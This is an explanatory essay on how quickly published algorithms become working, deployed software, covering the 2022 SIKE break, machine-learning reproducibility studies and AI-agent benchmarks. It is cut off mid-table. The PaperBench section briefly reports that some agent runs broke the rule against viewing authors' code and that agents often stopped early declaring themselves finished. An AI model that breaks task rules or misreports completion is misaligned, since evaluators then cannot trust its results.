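# How fast software and mathematical breakthroughs spread after publication, and what slows them

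## The argument and the steps from a paper to software in use

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, such as a method for sorting a list of names or finding the shortest route between two towns. Researchers usually announce a new algorithm in a paper that describes the procedure and offers some evidence that it works. A programmer can then write an implementation, which is working code based on the published description. The software reaches deployment when an organization, such as a bank or a hospital, uses it for real tasks.

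People usually have some warning before an invention changes much, because somebody has to build a factory or train a workforce first. They might have less warning with software, because a published algorithm can quickly become running code and copies are nearly free. Some forecasters therefore conclude that a breakthrough in software or mathematics could take effect almost as soon as it is published. That would leave little time to prepare for a broken encryption method or a jump in what AI systems can do.

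### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The publication contains the whole idea, so that a reader needs no secret ingredient and no apprenticeship with the inventor.
2. A skilled programmer can write an implementation from the description.
3. Copies of the implementation cost almost nothing.
4. The users already own machines that can run it.

If all four hold, little stands between the paper and its effects except a programmer's working time.

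A programmer can make a million copies of a file without waiting for a harvest or using a factory. A plant breeder with a new wheat variety starts with a small stock of seed and can get more only by sowing it. If every kilogram sown yields 50, a breeder who starts with one kilogram needs four harvests to pass a million, and only then can farmers plant the variety on any scale. For a new chip design, somebody must own or rent a factory that can make the chip, and the factory must make each one.

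*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010), a US study of how to foresee technologies that upset existing markets or ways of life, draws much the same contrast in terms of cost. It says that software development needs virtually no infrastructure beyond basic computing, while nanotechnology needs serious laboratories. Replicating a finished program can cost next to nothing, especially if its source code is open, and the report gives the F-22 Raptor fighter aircraft as an example of the expensive extreme. It also says that an imitator may find it easier than the innovator to cause a disruption, because the imitator has little money or sentiment invested in any one approach.

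This supports premise 3 well, but it supports premise 4 only where "basic computing" is enough. Some algorithms need far more compute (calculation and the hardware that supplies it) than most organisations have. The 23-month lag in copying the language model GPT-3 is an example. AI also complicates premise 3. A trained AI model consists of code and model weights, the numbers it has learned from data. The weights can be copied cheaply, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. A paper doesn't contain the weights, so anyone who has only the paper must pay to train the model.

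The committee noted that US academics generally publish fundamental research openly. That isn't enough to establish premise 1, because a paper can be free to read and still leave out a setting or a trick that its authors took for granted.

### Early versions of the argument

Parts of this argument are decades old. In *Tangled in the Threads*, a column on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's book *Secrets and Lies*, Udell (2000) listed "technique propagation" among the reasons to worry about attacks over the internet. One clever person finds a weakness, and the method then spreads quickly to people with spare time and no special skill. Udell added that the same mechanism helps defenders. His argument is closely related to this one, but it concerns the spread of a finished tool. It therefore doesn't need premise 2, since people can download and use the tool without being able to program.

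Schneier (2013) wrote *The Cryptopocalypse* in response to a warning about RSA, an encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to split very large numbers into their prime factors. He argued that fundamental mathematical advances happen only occasionally but can have huge effects, and that if factoring ever becomes easy, such an advance will be the reason. He did not expect this soon, because the recent results behind the warning did not apply to the kinds of numbers cryptographers use, and longer keys had so far been an easy way to stay ahead of better methods.

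Schneier's passage is about the size of the effect, and Udell's is about the speed of copying. Neither writer combines the four premises in these passages, so crediting either with inventing the argument would be a mistake.

### Five steps, and five meanings of "spread"

Suppose a paper describes a better algorithm for planning delivery van routes. Five things have to happen before the algorithm saves a delivery firm any fuel.

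Somebody has to notice the paper. At this step, "the algorithm has spread" can only mean that people know about it, and the evidence would be readership or citations.

A programmer then has to code it, and "spread" now refers to the number of working implementations.

The third step is obtaining data and hardware. The firm needs records of its addresses and delivery times, and enough compute to process them. The measure of spread at this step is the number of organisations that have both, which may be far smaller than the number of people who have the code.

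The next step is validation, which means checking that a result is correct or that a system works under the conditions of its intended use. For example, the planner should still produce sensible routes on a snowy Monday with two drivers off sick. "Spread" at this step means the number of independent confirmations. One kind is reproduction, in which an independent team obtains the published result. Running the code without errors isn't enough, since it may still produce worse routes than the paper reported.

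Finally, the firm has to install the software, which means connecting it to the order system, retiring the old planner and retraining the dispatchers. The firm counts toward adoption only after this step, because adoption is the share of possible users who have deployed the software.

These counts can differ widely for the same algorithm on the same day. A year after publication, for example, 5,000 people might have read the paper and 40 might have coded it, while six firms have the data, two have validated the planner, and one of the 10,000 firms that could use the planner does. Someone who looked at the readership would conclude that the idea had spread throughout the field, even though adoption was only 0.01%.

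A lag, the time between publication and some later step, is therefore meaningful only if the step is specified. Otherwise, people who argue about fast diffusion can have different steps in mind without realizing it. Someone who breaks an encryption scheme, as two researchers did with SIKE in 2022, needs only one working program to prove it, whether or not anyone else uses the program. But a better route planner hardly reduces national fuel consumption until thousands of firms use it.

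Users sometimes skip steps. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, gave the example of the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well an organisation develops software. Many companies adopted it well before its creators and others began to measure whether it improved anything. Programmers likewise wrote Java while the language's standard was still changing. Pfleeger judged that some of these rushes worked out and others were disastrous, as when organisations bought software design tools that later disappeared from the market, or trained staff in methods that nobody ended up using properly. Skipping validation shortens the lag, but users then find out whether the product works only after they have adopted it.

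Her review also raises some doubt about how far an idea can spread through written descriptions alone. She cited Berniker, who compared several ways organisations adopt technology and found that personal contact between developer and user was the most common and most effective. Zelkowitz studied technology transfer at NASA and concluded that it "requires far more than simply understanding a new technology." Both were writing about tools and working methods for software teams, which require more from their users than a faster sorting routine does, so the finding may not apply to a narrow algorithm that one programmer can add to an existing product.

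### Adding up the lag

When the steps follow one another, the lag to deployment is simply their sum:

total lag = noticing + coding + data and hardware + validation + installation

In another invented case, which leaves out noticing and installation for simplicity, coding takes 10 days, gathering data takes 200 and validation takes 300, for a total of 510 days. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes one day and the total falls to 501. Coding is the step people associate most with software, but speeding it up tenfold cuts the lag by less than 2%. Eliminating it entirely would still leave 500 days.

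If a step accounts for a share *s* of the total lag, making it *k* times faster reduces the total by the fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*). For a step that takes 10 of the 510 days, a tenfold speedup cuts the total by about 1.8%. Halving the validation time would save 150 days, or 29%. Validation is the bottleneck here, meaning that it sets the total lag and speeding up the other steps changes little.

Teams don't always work in sequence, of course. One person can write code while another collects data. The total lag is then the longest path through the work. To find it, note which steps must wait for which others, follow each chain of dependent steps from start to finish, and add up the days along each chain. The chain with the largest total sets the lag. If coding and data collection run side by side and validation has to wait for both, the sum becomes:

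max(10, 200) + 300 = 500 days

Faster coding now saves no time, because the programmer was already waiting for the data. Cutting data collection to 100 days would reduce the total to 400 days.

Faster coding shortens the lag much more when the other steps are short. If an algorithm needs no new data and anyone can check its output in a day, 10 days of coding makes the lag 11 days. Coding ten times faster reduces it to two days, a saving of 82%. Together, the four premises amount to the claim that a breakthrough will resemble this second case. Whether a given breakthrough does depends on data, machines and testing, not on the speed of programmers.

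### What the National Research Council committee concluded about speed

The National Academies' 2010 study contains one remark that supports the argument and another that seems to count against it. The first is in its methods chapter, *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, where the committee wrote that decisions on software may move much faster than decisions on agricultural genetic research because the development times and life cycles differ. This fits the contrast between the programmer and the plant breeder, but the claim is modest. The committee used the pair as an illustration while advising forecasters on how far ahead to look, and it gave no measured lags.

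The second remark is that a nascent technology "rarely becomes disruptive immediately." The National Research Council committee described six stages in a disruptive technology's life: theoretical conception, a laboratory prototype, a search for funding (where many falter), early niche markets, the mass market and eventual obsolescence. One of its examples is packet switching, the method of sending data in small separate blocks, which it dates to the 1950s. The method was first used in ARPANET, a network for the US Department of Defense, and almost three more decades passed before the internet opened to commercial use and was broadly deployed. Another example is the microcomputer, which arrived in 1970 but disrupted little until people had spreadsheets, word processors, e-mail and browsers to run on it.

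Both remarks can be true. The committee defined a nascent technology as one that requires entirely new structures and methods, and has been demonstrated in research but not yet refined enough for production. Packet switching fit that definition, but a faster way to compress video doesn't if it ships in the next update of a program people already use. The committee also knew of fast transitions. In home viewing, the ratio of VHS tapes to DVDs went from 9:1 to 1:9 in under five years, even though people had to buy a new machine.

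The four premises don't account for what users already have. The National Academies committee also observed in the methods chapter that, in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, a better product usually can't displace the older one at once unless it is substantially better in several respects, such as price, quality and convenience. A new algorithm can therefore satisfy all four premises and still lose to the old one.

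### Why adopters wait

The standard account of the last step comes from Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorts people by how early they adopt something. In the shares that Pfleeger quotes, innovators are the first 2.5% of the likely audience, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority another 34% and laggards the final 16%. These shares don't show how many years each group takes to adopt.

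Innovators enjoy the risk of adopting something new, but other groups have reasons to wait. The early majority thinks for some time and wants to see that the innovation has worked for others. The late majority wants most of the uncertainty gone, and laggards may move only when a manager or a customer orders them to. These reasons have little to do with the price of a copy. People are waiting to learn from one another's experience, which takes time to accumulate even when the software is free.

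Plotted against time, the share of adopters makes an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat. In 1969 Frank Bass put this into an equation, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, take as the starting point of their survey of the field:

d*F*/d*t* = (1 − *F*)(*p* + *qF*)

*F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. The factor (1 − *F*) is the fraction still to come. Each of them adopts at a rate with two parts, *p* for people who act on their own initiative and *qF* for people who copy others, and the second part grows as adoption does. Solving the equation for the moment when half have adopted gives:

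*t* = ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

With invented values of *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 per year, about 2.4% have adopted the algorithm after one year and half after roughly 7.4 years. A programmer who codes the algorithm in one day instead of ten starts this curve nine days earlier without changing its shape. The curve gets steeper only if *p* or *q* rises. A vendor that pushes the new code to every customer in an automatic update would steepen it, because customers then make no separate decision to adopt.

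The basic model also assumes that everyone in the market eventually adopts, but many innovations never spread that far. Langrené and colleagues repeat Rogers's example of the Dvorak keyboard, which its inventor introduced in 1932 as an improvement on the QWERTY layout. Rogers describes it as the better design, but it still hasn't caught on.

### The thirty-year rule

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a much more pessimistic estimate for computing inventions. He wrote that a breakthrough typically takes thirty years to get from the first laboratory prototype to commercial ubiquity, in a passage reprinted in Mother Jones' *Here’s Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial* (2013). New techniques took a decade or more to mature among researchers, and turning them into a viable product could take another. Lee generalised from the computer mouse, whose history he described in *The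 Washington Post* in July 2013, after the death of its inventor, Douglas Engelbart. *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes his chronology: a first prototype in 1963, a famous demonstration in 1968, Apple's first successful mouse-based computer in 1984 and dominance with Windows 95. On that basis, Lee expected commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s, counting from a car that drove itself long distances in 2005.

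Lee credited the rule to the computer scientist Bill Buxton, who stated it a little less strictly. In *The Long Nose of Innovation*, Buxton (2008) wrote that 20 years from inception to ubiquity was typical and that 30 was "not at all unusual." He drew on a report that his colleague Butler Lampson had presented to a board of the National Research Council. The report traced technologies such as time-sharing, local networks and relational databases from inception until each became a billion-dollar industry. Buxton inferred that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old.

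Even if Buxton is right, a breakthrough could still take effect in weeks, mostly because the two claims measure different periods. Buxton counts from the first inception of an idea, often long before anybody could have written down a complete procedure, while premise 1 assumes that the complete procedure is already in print. He also stops counting very late, when the idea has become a billion-dollar industry. His sample includes only successes. According to *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008), a note from the Computing Research Association, the chart behind the report first appeared in a 1995 study that had selected nine billion-dollar sectors shaped by federally supported research. The chart would therefore leave out a small algorithm that was added to existing products within a year but never led to a new industry.

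Evidence closer to plain software comes from a 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle, which Pfleeger summarises. They followed ideas such as structured programming, abstract data types and the Unix operating system from the formulation of the concept to the point where popularisation could begin. This took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23. Once developed, a technology took a further 7.5 years on average to become widely available. Pfleeger fairly objected that the study lumped together standards, methods and products, which makes the average hard to interpret. Several of the cases also required programmers to change how they worked, which a new algorithm inside a familiar program does not. Even so, the 7.5-year average suggests that a technology does not spread fast simply because it is software.

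The blogger Kevin Drum, commenting in Mother Jones on Lee's article, proposed a more specific cause for the mouse's long delay. A mouse isn't much use without a graphical display of windows and icons, and the Z80, a popular early microprocessor, was too weak to run a useful one. The later Motorola 68000 could barely run one on a small black-and-white screen. A decent display at a reasonable price became possible only with the processors of the late 1980s and early 1990s. If he is right, premise 4 did not hold for a good part of the thirty years, and an algorithm that runs on an ordinary laptop would avoid that part of the delay.

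## The 2022 attack that broke SIKE encryption

All four premises held for an attack on SIKE, an encryption scheme that was a candidate to become a US standard. Castryck and Decru (2022) described the attack in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which they posted online with working code on 30 July 2022. Nine days later, anyone with a laptop could break SIKE using free software.

### What SIKE was for

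SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an internet connection that strangers can read, so that their users could exchange encrypted messages. It was based on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. A large quantum computer could break the key-exchange methods in everyday use, so in 2016 NIST, the US standards body, announced a public search for encryption that would withstand one.

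Jao led the team of 17 designers, some from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, that submitted SIKE in November 2017. According to Communications of the ACM, NIST admitted 69 of 82 candidates to the first round. SIKE advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. By then NIST had picked one key-exchange method, Kyber, for standardisation. It wanted a second that relied on a different mathematical problem, in case somebody solved the one behind Kyber.

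SIKE's public keys were small, which made it attractive for devices with slow connections. But it needed a lot of computation, and the mathematical problem it relied on was new. In the talk *The Case for SIKE*, Costello, one of the designers, quoted the doubts of NIST's Daniel Apon: "the problem is relatively new. Who knows here?"

### How the attack works

The secret in SIKE is an isogeny, a kind of map between elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 6*x*² + *x*, which is SIKE's starting curve. Any two points on the curve can be added to get a third. SIKE does this arithmetic in a finite number system whose size depends on a huge prime, *p*. An isogeny sends the sum of two points on one curve to the sum of their images on the other.

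Short isogenies link the curves into a vast network. One party, called Bob, takes a secret walk through it, choosing among three directions at each step, and publishes the curve where he ends up. The other party, Alice, does the same with a different kind of step. In SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed to NIST, Bob takes 137 steps, which gives about 10⁶⁵ possible walks. Nobody knew a practical way to find his walk from the starting and final curves alone, and the 2022 attack doesn't provide one.

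To arrive at the same curve, though, Alice and Bob need more than each other's curves, so each also publishes where their secret map sends two agreed points. Because the map preserves addition, anyone can then work out where it sends every combination of those two points. SIKEp434 has 2⁴³² such combinations. Cryptographers had worried about this extra information for years without finding a way to break SIKE with it.

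Castryck and Decru found one in a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem concerns two elliptic curves combined into a single surface. One can walk from that surface to others, much as Bob walks from curve to curve, but hardly any of them split back into two elliptic curves. Two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) said in a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, that roughly *p*³/2880 surfaces don't split and *p*²/288 do. The chance that a randomly picked surface splits is therefore about 10/*p*, which for SIKEp434 is one in 10¹²⁹. Kani's theorem gives the conditions under which a walk ends on a surface that splits, including the existence of a suitable map between the two original curves.

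An attacker can use this to test guesses about Bob's walk. She guesses the next step, uses his published points to set up the matching surface and walk, and checks whether the final surface splits by seeing whether one calculated number is zero. If the surface splits, her guess was almost certainly right.

Every isogeny has a size, called its degree, and the theorem also requires two maps whose degrees add up to a suitable total, here a power of two. In the small example from Castryck and Decru's conference talk on *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), Bob's map has degree 3³ = 27 and the total is 2⁶ = 64, so the attacker must supply a helper map of degree 64 − 27 = 37. SIKE's starting curve makes this easy, because mathematicians know a simple map from that curve to itself. That map yields a helper whenever the required degree has the form *u*² + 4*v*², as 37 does (1² + 4 ×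 3²). If the degree doesn't have that form, the attacker guesses several of Bob's steps at once, which changes the degree she needs.

With SIKEp434 she has to guess the first two steps together, which takes 4.5 tests on average. Each of the other 135 steps takes one test if her first guess is right and two if it's wrong, since after two failures only one direction remains:

4.5 + 135 × (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 229.5 tests

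So about 230 tests replace a search through 10⁶⁵ walks. In *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, Pope (2022) measured 3.4 seconds per test on a laptop, so 230 tests would take about 13 minutes. Longer keys, the easy defence for RSA, don't help here because each extra step in Bob's walk adds only one or two tests, each slightly slower.

The table gives the running times. The first two rows are practice targets that Microsoft had published as challenges, with a $50,000 prize for the 217-bit one. The levels are NIST's security grades, and level 1 is meant to match AES-128, a standard cipher, in strength.

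| Target | Castryck and Decru, July 2022 | Pope, August 2022 | Castryck and Decru, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182-bit challenge | 4 min | not run | 55 s |
| 217-bit challenge | 6 min | 2 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 (level 1) | 62 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 (level 2) | 2 h 19 min | 15 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 (level 3) | 8 h 15 min | 25 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 (level 5) | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 h | 3 h 15 min |

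All the 2022 runs used a single processor core, as did the later ten-minute run on SIKEp434. The machines differed, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

### The first two weeks

The paper reached the relevant experts almost at once. Doge Protocol, a member of NIST's public mailing list, posted a link to it on the evening of 30 July (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Jao replied 14 minutes later that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive." But he'd had a head start. Castryck told Communications of the ACM that he and Decru had informed the SIKE team on 22 July, so the designers may have needed up to eight days to convince themselves the attack worked. Sutherland planned to run the code live during his talk on 1 August.

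Most cryptographers couldn't run the attack. Castryck and Decru had written their code for Magma, an expensive, closed-source mathematics program available only through certain institutions. Its free online version stops after two minutes, and even the easiest challenge took four. Giacomo Pope, a cryptographer at the security firm NCC Group, decided to rewrite the attack for SageMath, which is free. By his account, going from an empty project to an efficient attack took 24 hours.

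Much of the work was routine translation. Magma numbers list items from one and SageMath from zero, so Pope kept hitting off-by-one errors until the program ran. The serious obstacle was the step that combines two curves into a surface, where the original code solved five equations in four unknowns. Magma did this quickly, but SageMath displayed a warning that it was using a "very slow toy implementation." Pope tried a smaller version of the problem with a 64-bit prime and gave up after waiting half an hour.

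He then asked for help on Twitter. Three people suggested ways to solve the equations, but none worked well enough in SageMath. A fourth, Rémy Oudompheng, avoided the equations by mapping the two points to the surface separately and adding the results. With his method, the program recovered a secret key from the 64-bit problem in 44 seconds.

The free version was still far too slow on full-sized keys, because SageMath rebuilt the same number system and rechecked that *p* was prime thousands of times. Oudompheng made it store the result, and the code then broke the 217-bit challenge in about 13 minutes. An overnight run broke SIKEp434 in an hour and a half. He then simplified the mathematics of the slowest function, which more than tripled the speed, and by 8 August the free version was faster than the original.

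Pope's program is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because he had Castryck and Decru's code in front of him and was mostly translating it, not writing a program from a description. He needed outside help with the one step he couldn't translate directly. Another extension suggests that coding can take longer when there is less to copy. Castryck and Decru wrote that using small primes other than 2 and 3 would change nothing essential in the attack, although the formulas would be more complicated. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru attack on SIDH with general primes*, a thesis by Laflamme that Jao supervised, took up that coding problem but appeared only in January 2024. The gap overstates the difficulty, since theses follow academic calendars.

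The theory moved faster. On 30 July Jao had mentioned a possible repair, starting from a random curve whose maps to itself nobody knew, but he also warned that "attacks always get better, never worse." Pope (2023) recounts in *Eurocrypt 2023* that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale published an independently discovered attack a week after the first paper. It worked from any starting curve, but its running time grew faster with key size than the first attack's. Damien Robert then removed that drawback by using eight-dimensional objects instead of surfaces. He also proved that his method was efficient, whereas Castryck and Decru had relied partly on an unproven assumption.

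On 10 August the cryptographer Chris Peikert told the mailing list that a two-page paper, presumably Robert's, claimed to break the repaired scheme. If so, the proposed repair had lasted 11 days. On 12 August Oudompheng (2022) explained in *A Note on Implementing Direct Isogeny Determination in the Castryck-Decru SIKE Attack* how to get all the remaining digits of the key in one calculation once the first few were known. In *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, Castryck credited that shortcut to Maino and Martindale, Oudompheng, Christophe Petit and Benjamin Wesolowski.

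NIST moved more slowly. It did not expect to decide on the fourth-round candidates for another 18 to 24 months, according to FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate’s future uncertain, with second attack proposed*. It eventually ruled SIKE out, and the designers now say on the SIKE website that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used." The attack did not affect the methods NIST had already chosen, which use different mathematics.

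### Why it went so fast

Castryck and Decru published their code with the paper, so anyone who had Magma could run the attack without writing their own. The attack needed only data that SIKE users publish anyway, and it could run on an ordinary processor.

Verifying the attack also took almost no effort, which is true of few inventions. A sceptic could generate a key pair, give the program only the public key and see whether it recovered the secret key. For somebody else's key, she could calculate the public key that belongs to the recovered secret and compare it with the real one. Checking whether the two matched required no expert judgment.

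NIST's contest also helped the paper spread, because it had already gathered the people most likely to understand it on one mailing list. A single working implementation was enough to break SIKE, so the attack didn't depend on other people adopting it.

Defending against the attack took more work. xx network, which made a messaging app that used SIDH, wrote a notice titled *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx* the day the paper appeared. It told users that their messages were still safe because the app also used conventional encryption, but that the quantum-resistant part would have to be replaced. xx network expected to switch to CSIDH, a related scheme that doesn't publish the extra points. Until the new software was ready, users had no quantum-resistant protection. If SIKE had been a standard on millions of machines, attackers would probably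 have had a working tool long before most of those machines had a replacement.

### Kani's theorem and the wait before the paper

The theorem had been in print for 25 years, but there was no SIDH to attack until 2011. From then on, both the theorem and the extra points were public, yet nearly 11 years, or about 4,000 days, passed before anyone published an attack that combined them. The free version followed nine days after the paper, so if Pope had finished his rewrite instantly, the total would have been only about 0.2% shorter.

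Many researchers were looking for weaknesses. The list of security studies on the SIKE website includes a 2019 paper by Martindale and Lorenz Panny, *How to Not Break SIDH*. A 2020 study they both worked on used the extra points to attack variants of SIDH, but the method did not work on the versions proposed to NIST. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's project, argued in Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* that the break showed the evaluation process was working. The process did keep a broken scheme from becoming a standard, but NIST had been evaluating SIKE for more than four and a half years by then, and the attack depended on two researchers seeing a use for an old theorem, which no timetable could have guaranteed.

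One reason for the wait may be that Kani was writing for a different audience. His paper's title, *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials*, was unlikely to attract someone trying to break a key exchange. The mathematics was also difficult. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, said in remarks reposted by StatNano (2022) that he couldn't think of another attack that had used such deep mathematics compared with the system it broke. Castryck and Decru had already published work on maps between surfaces of this kind, so they were better placed than most to see the connection. Maino and Martindale independently reached a similar attack that summer, which suggests that the necessary background had become more common among cryptographers by 2022, though two teams are weak evidence of a trend.

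Slow reading accounts for only part of the 11 years, because the attack also required invention. Kani's theorem isn't an algorithm and contains nothing about secret keys, so Castryck and Decru still had to devise the step-by-step test and find a way to build the helper map.

The long delay before the attack offered forecasters little reassurance, because nobody could tell when it would end. Kani's theorem was no more conspicuous in June 2022 than in 2011. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July, and the attack was online 25 days later.

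## How often published methods can be turned into working code

Pope had code to copy when he rewrote the SIKE attack, so his success is weak evidence for premise 2, that a skilled programmer can work from the description alone. The best evidence comes from machine learning, where several teams have tried to reimplement large sets of published methods. One programmer tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without using the authors' code and failed on more than a third.

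### What papers leave out

A machine-learning paper usually describes a model and a procedure for training it, which means adjusting its weights until it does some task well. The researcher picks the procedure's settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. A paper can explain a new idea clearly and still omit the learning rate, the hyperparameter that controls how far each correction moves the weights. If the learning rate is too high, training may never settle down, and if it is too low, training can take far too long.

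Data preparation is another common gap. A reader told only that "we trained on product reviews" can't tell whether the authors removed duplicates, shortened long reviews or dropped those in other languages, and any of these choices can change the result. Authors also tend to leave out what failed. If they tried four versions and only the fourth worked, a reader may spend weeks trying the first three. Some knowledge is left out because the authors don't realise they have it. For example, they may know from habit what a healthy training run looks like in its first hour, and stop bad runs early.

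In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) recalled the main obstacles to reproducing the 255 papers. Some had ambiguous notation or skipped a step entirely. Others gave a formula but not the derivative his program needed, and deriving it himself sometimes led to different results. In other cases his code seemed to match the description, but a missing "minor" detail made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the published result was false. Page limits may be part of the reason, since the papers he found hardest to follow were about three to six pages shorter than the others.

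Authors can fill many of these gaps by releasing their code, but the code may have gaps too. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (Timperley, Herckis and colleagues, 2021) found that almost two thirds of papers at four leading software-engineering venues came with code, data or similar material. It also cited earlier work showing that such material often lacks documentation or depends on software that the authors didn't list. In AI, DeepMind released AlphaFold without its training code, and DeepSeek left details out of its recipe for the R1 model.

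### One programmer and 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to write working code for papers published from 1984 onwards, each of which proposed at least one new method. He excluded a paper if he had seen its authors' code before succeeding, or if he knew the authors well. He could use standard software libraries but had to code the method himself.

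He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Very large speedups only had to match roughly, so a 300-fold speedup was enough if the paper claimed 700-fold. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%, and failed on 93. His success rate was about the same for older and newer papers.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were linked to success. Readability had the strongest link. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation, bugs aside. He reproduced all 45 papers that took a single reading and 117 of the other 210 (56%). This measure is of little use for forecasting, because the number of readings is known only after someone has tried to implement the paper.

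Most of the other features are easier to judge in advance:

| Feature | Link with successful reproduction |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters stated | More success |
| More tables per page | More success |
| More equations per page | Less success |
| Longer, more difficult code | Less success |
| Mostly theory, little on practical use | Less success |
| Outline of the algorithm in code-like form | More success if very detailed or absent, less if it was a terse list of steps |
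| Hardware needed | More success with a graphics processor, none with a cluster of computers |
| Main topic | More success in deep learning, none in Bayesian methods or fairness |
| Authors answered questions | 22 of 26 reproduced, against 1 of 24 when nobody answered |

The failures on clusters are striking because Raff had access to one. He suspected that papers leave out details of how the authors organised their machines, but he couldn't test this. His success rate without using the authors' code did not differ significantly between papers with released code and those without.

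Authors' replies to Raff are the most direct evidence against premise 1, the claim that the publication contains the whole idea. For 50 of the 255 papers, Raff contacted the authors. These papers were probably harder than average, since he reproduced 68% of the other 205 without a reply. When authors answered, he nearly always succeeded. The simplest explanation is that they had information the paper lacked. But authors who answer e-mail may also write more careful papers, and Raff acknowledged that a reply might have motivated him to keep going.

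Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, worked out the dates for 90 of his 162 successful implementations from his own records. The median time from starting on a paper to finishing the implementation was 53.5 days. The mean was 218.8 days because some papers took years, including one that took four and a half. These are calendar days, and he was often working on other things. The figures leave out his failed attempts, which have no finishing date.

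These results depend on one person's skills and interests. Raff is not an expert in every topic he covered, so a specialist might have done better in some of them. But many of the methods were already popular, and he could consult lecture notes about them, which would have made his success rate higher than for brand-new ideas. His attempts also predate AI coding tools.

### PaperBench and the 48-hour comparison

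*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can turn published methods into working code. An agent is a language model that can act on its own, for example by writing files, running programs and reading the output. The test uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected as highlights. For each paper, the agent must write all the code from scratch and run the experiments. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. Ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero.

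For grading, the team worked with an author of each paper to break it down into small requirements, 8,316 in all. These cover whether the code correctly implements parts of the method, whether particular experiments ran, and whether the results match the paper. When the agent finishes, the test reruns the agent's code on a clean machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in. A language model then marks each requirement as passed or failed, because a human expert would need tens of hours for each attempt. Its marks agreed fairly well with human ones, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

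The requirements form a tree, and each branch has a weight. Suppose a paper has two branches, one with a weight of 3 and the other with a weight of 1. An agent that earns 50% on the first and 100% on the second scores:

(3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%

The agent could have averaged 21% by earning partial credit on every paper without completing any, so the score doesn't mean that it reproduced a fifth of them.

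Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main 2025 experiment, 21.0%, with up to 12 hours per paper for each agent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or were stuck. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%, so the scores depended heavily on the instructions and tools given to the model.

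For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers part-time, with access to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers used for the main comparison, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first, but its score barely improved after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours.

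The human participants were qualified and worked on papers they had chosen as ones they could handle, but they met well under half of the weighted requirements in two days. This is evidence against the idea that a programmer needs only a few days, especially since Starace and colleagues also gave people and agents a list of clarifications from the original authors. Still, a full score is a very high bar. The team found that even the original authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs, and wouldn't be expected to earn 100%.

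A cheaper version of PaperBench checks only whether the code looks right. With the same setup, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full test, so writing plausible code was clearly easier for it than reproducing the published results.

### Newer results

Scores have risen since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, built a team of agents that keep notes in shared files, so each new agent can see what others have tried. With the model GLM-5, this system averaged 33.7% on all 20 PaperBench papers, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex scored 29.5%. They allowed 24 hours per paper and used a different model to grade the results, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. The 33.7% also can't be compared directly with the human score of 41.4%, which covers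 only three papers.

GLM-5 scored 22.6% with the simple setup from the original test, so better organisation added 11 points without a new model. The best system's scores also varied by paper, from 8% on a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to 61% on a statistical method.

A September 2026 test shows more directly how much success depends on what authors release. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and picked one central result from each, in the version that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. An agent passed only if it ran an experiment itself and got the same number, within a set tolerance. Four agents tried each paper once.

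| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
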